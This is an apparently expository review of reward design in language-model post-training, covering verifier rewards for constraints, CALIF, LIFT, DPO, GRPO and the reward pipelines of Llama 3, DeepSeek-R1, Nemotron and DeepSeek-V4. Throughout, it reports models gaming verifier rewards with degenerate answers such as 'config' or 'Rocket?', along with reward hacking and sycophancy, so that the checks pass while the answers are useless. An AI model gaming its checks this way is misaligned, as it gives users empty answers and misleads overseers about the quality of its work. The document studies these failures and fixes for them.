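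Among frontier models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. All the models the researchers compared answered well when given the request alone, and less well when a constraint was added. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for the quality of an explanation written without a constraint. When the explanation also had to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00.

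Frontier models differ in too many ways for this to show that training on verifiers is the cause. The versions of OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning allow a closer comparison. In all three matched pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints and answered less well. That stage also trained the models on other tasks, however, so Yoon and colleagues ran their own experiment. They trained five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (counting two of them twice, with and without written reasoning) on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. These are the averages on IFBench:

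| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Verifier reward with Yoon and colleagues' correction | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraint before training, so the loss doesn't seem to come only from constraints that are hard to meet without writing a worse answer. One prompt asks what a piece of Python code does and forbids using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound three-sentence explanation that met the limit, but afterwards it answered only "config".

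Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

A verifier reward is a proxy for the first factor, whether the response satisfies the constraints. It omits the second, how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. In the smallest model, the average log-probability per token of responses given only the request fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during training, which corresponds to a drop in typical token probability from about 22% to 0.3%.

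Simply rewarding likely text creates another loophole. When the researchers tried this, responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, full of predictable repetition, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their correction, CALIF, rewards a middle range instead. Before training, the model writes one response with the constraints and one without. The researchers measure how likely each is given the request alone and call the two averages $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $V$ is the share of constraints satisfied and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of a new response, the reward is

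$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response below the range gets credit for its constraints but no bonus, and a response above it gets neither. Removing the lower limit reduced the smallest model's quality score to 2.16, the same as with the verifier reward alone, and removing the upper limit reduced it to 3.51.

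A stronger KL penalty isn't an adequate substitute for CALIF. With a penalty strong enough to keep the smallest model's answers as good as before, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% for CALIF.

CALIF kept less than half of the verifier reward's gain in constraint satisfaction, though some of the lost gain came from responses like "config". On three other benchmarks that score responses with lists of criteria instead of programs, the corrected models beat the untrained ones on 40 of 45 measures, compared with only 14 for the models trained on the verifier alone. This suggests that much of what models learned from the verifier reward was how to pass checks done by programs.

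Language models supplied all the quality ratings, and the rating instructions asked for depth and creativity, which may penalise short but adequate answers. This could make the average loss in quality look larger than people would judge it to be, although a one-word answer to a question about code is inadequate even without a preference for length.

### Constraints tied to parts of a document

Another approach turns the task itself into constraints. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a topic and an outline and asks it to draft a document in which each section has its own constraints. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and cover the event's origins. Programs check the language and how often the word appears in that section only, and a language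 model judges the content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%, so a response with correct formatting but no real content scores close to zero.

The benchmark also has "flat" tasks, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response, as IFEval and IFBench do. These are average scores for some of the 17 models tested, where 1 is perfect:

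| Model | Constraints tied to sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Strong models can therefore handle dozens of constraints in one document if each applies to a single passage. The flat scores are harder to interpret, because GPT-5 nano, a small model, matched GPT-5.5 on them, and the number of constraints doesn't explain why several strong models did so poorly. The judge model is also imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations (1 would mean no missed violations or false alarms).

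Goldstein and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either their own document tasks or IFTrain, whose reward ignores content. With IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. The model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.43 on IFBench but fell slightly, from 0.392 to 0.374, on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts. Training on the document tasks did not cause this collapse in length. Neither did training on a version without outlines, which looks more like IFTrain but still rewards content, so the document format probably isn't what prevented the collapse.

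Rewarding content kept the model from gaming the constraints, but training on the document tasks did little to improve how well it followed other kinds of instruction. Its score on the new benchmark nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.82, while its scores on IFBench and AdvancedIF each rose by less than 0.01.

### Keeping a quality score beside the checks

A more direct remedy is to keep an overall score as well. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this with an ordinary reward model trained on preferences. With $V$ for the total from the programs, $S$ for the reward model's score and a threshold of 7, which was about its average score, the combined reward is

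$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

How well this works depends on how many points each constraint is worth. Suppose the reward model scores both full answers about the moon landing above the threshold and "Rocket?" below it:

| Response | Constraints met | Reward at 1 point per constraint | Reward at 1 point for all three |
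|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 3 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| "Rocket?" | 3 of 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Response B scores highest either way, but when each constraint is worth one point, "Rocket?" still scores higher than A. A policy that rarely produces a response like B could therefore learn to write empty responses like "Rocket?".

In practice, the combined reward restored most of the lost chat quality and gave up most of the gain on new constraints:

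| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

This is one run with one threshold, so a better balance may exist. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off can be smaller. They tested a bonus of 0.1 for responses that satisfied at least one constraint and that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average. With this bonus, a 4-billion-parameter model with written reasoning reached 41.0% constraint satisfaction and a quality score of 5.32, compared with 43.3% and 4.95 for CALIF. The quality score somewhat overstates the bonus's benefit, because training and testing used the same rating instructions.

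Both experiments use the quality score only to sort responses into acceptable and not acceptable. Once a response is over the threshold, a higher score adds no reward, so the policy gains less from padding its answers or sounding more confident. That should limit over-optimisation, though neither study compared using a threshold with adding the full score to the reward. A threshold also can't help if the reward model wrongly accepts a bad response.

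Models trained only with programs checking their answers wrote worse answers in all three studies that looked for the problem, which is a strong reason to keep some measure of overall quality. There is a weaker case for using a reward model trained on human preferences as that measure, because a general checklist item, content requirements and the model's own earlier probabilities all did a similar job. No study has compared all of them on the same model with human judges.

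## How later models use helpfulness rewards, 2023 to 2026

InstructGPT combined human comparisons, a reward model that gives each response a single score, and PPO. Later developers replaced these parts one at a time. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped PPO but kept the single-score reward model. By mid-2026, DeepSeek and the chip maker NVIDIA were training models on written judgments instead of single scores. Human comparisons have lasted longest; Meta and NVIDIA still relied on them, while DeepSeek used language models for most of the judging.

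### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which gives each response its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

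Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\rho(B \mid x)}\right)$$

The right side now contains only the probabilities that two language models assign to the responses. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, takes the chosen response as A and the rejected one as B, and minimises $-\log$ of the probability that A is preferred to B over the recorded comparisons.

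Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2. The scaled difference is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the policy in effect predicts a 62% chance that a labeler would pick the chosen response. The size of the next update from this pair is proportional to the remaining 38%, as in ordinary reward model training. Without that weighting, the language model can degenerate.

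The difference is also 0.5 if the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 1 and that of the rejected response by 6. DPO's loss can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Partly to prevent this, Meta's Llama 3 team added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability.

DPO needs the same comparisons as the 2022 recipe and makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it learns the annotators' view of helpfulness, including any mistakes they share. It also keeps the KL penalty, through $\beta$ and the starting model. Removing the separate reward network doesn't restrict what the policy can learn. The paper proves that the log ratio between the policy and the starting model can represent essentially any reward function, apart from an offset for each prompt that comparisons can't determine anyway. In its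 experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of responses and never scores what the policy currently writes. Evidence from mathematics suggests that this is a disadvantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training on correct solutions sampled from the starting model with training on correct solutions sampled from the policy as it changed. The two methods did about equally well at first, but the second was clearly better later in training. In the online version of DPO that Raychev and colleagues used, the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses, so it again needs a reward model to judge them.

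### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the reward and PPO's clipped update but drops the value network. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because only the last token of a response normally gets a score. GRPO uses the other responses to the same prompt as the standard of comparison:

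1. Sample a group of $G$ responses from the current policy.
2. Score each one, which gives $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Compute each response's advantage, and give it to every token in that response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

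Here are four responses to the moon-landing prompt. Their average score is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.72.

| Response | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively, simple explanation | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| Correct but dull explanation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Explanation full of jargon | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.28 |
| List of further requests | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.39 |

The update makes every token of the lively explanation more likely, including those in any weak sentence it contains.

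Adding 100 to all four scores would not change the advantages, which suits reward models trained on comparisons. But dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.616, 0.608, 0.604 and 0.596 would give the same advantages as those in the table, even though under the Bradley-Terry model labelers would prefer the best response to the worst only 50.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the table's scores. GRPO can therefore update the model as strongly in response to noise as to a real difference.

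GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it uses less memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO training keeps the policy and the reference model in memory but doesn't need a value network. But GRPO usually samples many more responses per prompt than PPO does. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses for each prompt.

The evidence that GRPO also gives better results is weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares it with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. In PPO, $\lambda$ sets how far the algorithm relies on the value network's predictions. PPO did much worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at the common default of 0.95, but nearly as well at 1.0. DeepSeek also argues that value networks are especially unsuited to long reasoning, since a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

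DeepSeek also loosened PPO's other restraints. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, it set the clip range to 10, compared with InstructGPT's 0.2, because a tight limit cut off the updates for many tokens. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved from a recent version rather than from its starting point.

### Llama 3: the same signal with a new optimiser

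For Llama 3, Meta still had people talk with its models and compare two responses at each turn, grading how strongly they preferred one. About 82% of the comparisons were general English conversations, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. Labelers could now also improve the response they had chosen by editing it or prompting the model to revise it. This produced rankings of three responses, with the edited one first. The reward model used Llama 2's loss without the margin.

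*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two uses of these comparisons. Meta trained a reward model on all of them and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning. It then ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, which came from its strongest recent models and so were closer to what the policy would write. It ran the whole cycle six times. DPO replaced PPO at Meta, but the reward model stayed in use. The team had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power and did better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval.

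The reward model also helped filter training data. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama 3 model gave it full marks for accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two methods often disagreed, and using both found more of the good examples in Meta's internal test than using either alone.

### DeepSeek-R1: a helpfulness score for the last 400 steps

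DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before a final summary for the user. DeepSeek trained it mostly on mathematics, code and logic, where programs can check the answer. For general requests such as creative writing and role-play, DeepSeek used a helpfulness reward model that still gives a single score but was trained on comparisons labelled by AI.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward model's training set contained 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar overall, to make the reward model less likely to favor longer responses.

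The helpfulness model scores only the final summary because DeepSeek wanted to judge what is useful to the user while interfering with the reasoning as little as possible. A separate safety model scores both the reasoning and the summary, since harmful content could appear in either. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model supplies the reward. An unsafe answer to a prompt in the helpfulness set therefore gets no safety penalty, whereas Meta's cutoff for Llama 2-Chat was meant to catch such answers.

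DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to *reward hacking*, or raising the score without doing what people want. In the run it published as an example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces programming contests. This could be over-optimisation, as DeepSeek believes, or the kind of loss seen in InstructGPT's results on public benchmarks, where training on one kind of task made the model worse at another. Contest results don't show whether people liked the model's general answers less.

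If the batches were as large as in the first stage, these 400 steps of R1's training used about 205,000 responses, not far below the 256,000 in InstructGPT's whole PPO run. Many of R1's responses, however, were for reasoning tasks.

### Generative reward models in use

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as its generative reward model, or judge. The judge takes a conversation and two candidate responses, generates an analysis of each response's strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two. NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO on public preference data and synthetic safety examples, rewarding it for matching the ranking and scores in the data.

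Suppose a judge writes four judgments of the same pair, and three reach the verdict that people gave. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, the three correct judgments each have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training makes the reasoning in all three more likely, whether or not it was sound, because the reward depends only on the verdict. The method can still improve accuracy a lot. Raychev and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter judge of stories, whose accuracy rose from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training the judge to imitate a larger model's written judgments raised its accuracy only to 64.7%. But in their experiments, greater accuracy didn't usually lead to better policies.

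Written judgments take a lot of compute. An ordinary reward model scores 16 responses in 16 passes, but comparing every pair takes 120 written judgments. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a method from the online retailer Shopee that uses less compute. Its judge compares each response with a reference answer, where one exists, and can declare a tie. The reward is 1 if the response is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. Surpassing the reference earns no extra reward, which reduces the incentive to pad responses but also removes the incentive to be more helpful than the reference.

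*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge as Nemotron 3 Nano, with an adjustment for response length and a bonus for good, concise responses, which suggests that judges that reason in writing still need a correction for length. NVIDIA also found that training a policy to answer both with and without written reasoning slightly improved its benchmark results but made it significantly worse at following instructions, so the company ran this stage only with reasoning switched on.

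In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks that programs can't check, the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with very few human annotations, but its description includes no comparison with an ordinary reward model.

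The final V4 model learns from these judgments indirectly. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, using GRPO for the reinforcement learning. The final model then wrote its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. This method, *on-policy distillation*, replaced the last round of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek's previous model.

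| Model | Source of the helpfulness signal | Form | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings by contractors | Single score | PPO |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Comparisons and edits by labelers | Single score for choosing samples; comparisons used directly in DPO | Rejection sampling, then DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Comparisons labelled by DeepSeek-V3 | Single score | GRPO |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Public human preference data | Written judgment, then scores and a ranking | GRPO |
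| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) | The same data as Nemotron 3 Nano | The same, adjusted for length | Recipe similar to Nemotron 3 Nano's |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rubrics and a few human annotations | Written judgment by the policy itself | GRPO, then distillation |

### Whose view of helpfulness the model learns

Whichever optimiser is used, the preferences that count are those of the people judging the answers. Llama 3 learned from the judgments of people following Meta's instructions. Part of NVIDIA's data came from Chatbot Arena, whose users vote on answers to their own questions. These users know what they meant to ask, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to guess what customers wanted. However, Arena users may also be easier to flatter.

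A reward model trained on AI-labelled comparisons learns to predict another model's judgements. DeepSeek-V3's judgements also depended on the prompt that DeepSeek wrote for it. Under the prompt in *DeepSeek-R1*, the judge must first answer the question itself, then compare both responses with its own answer and correct any mistakes. A factual error in its own answer may therefore lead it to mark down a correct response. The judge must then consider whether the responses are helpful, relevant and concise, and treat asking for clarification as better than guessing when a request is ambiguous.

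Wang and colleagues argue that a reward built this way inherits the judge's blind spots and its preferences in language, which the policy can learn to exploit. DeepSeek's random ordering and balanced lengths address two known biases, but developers can only correct for biases they have noticed. Human views still influence the reward indirectly, because the judge has usually had preference training itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with bringing that model closer to human preferences.

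A generative reward model trained on human labels still learns to predict the labelers' choices. Developers can inspect its written reasoning, though that reasoning may not be the real basis for its judgment. Rubrics shift more of the decision to their writers, who define in advance what counts as a good answer.

DeepSeek-V4 uses its policy as its own judge, so the judge has the same knowledge as the policy, as Touvron and colleagues wanted. But the judge also shares the policy's factual errors. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and judges that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. Rubrics and human annotations can correct only the mistakes they cover.

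### What closed laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic described their 2022 methods in detail. Anthropic's later research on sycophancy shows that the company trained Claude 2 against a learned preference model in 2023. In its 2025 account of the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI named users' clicks as one of several reward signals, but it didn't give the signals' weights, describe the reward models behind them or name the optimiser.

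For GPT-4o, the first column of the table above could be filled in only partly, and the other two not at all. Published reports from Meta, DeepSeek and NVIDIA show that alternatives to the 2022 recipe work at large scale, but they don't show which of them OpenAI or Anthropic uses.
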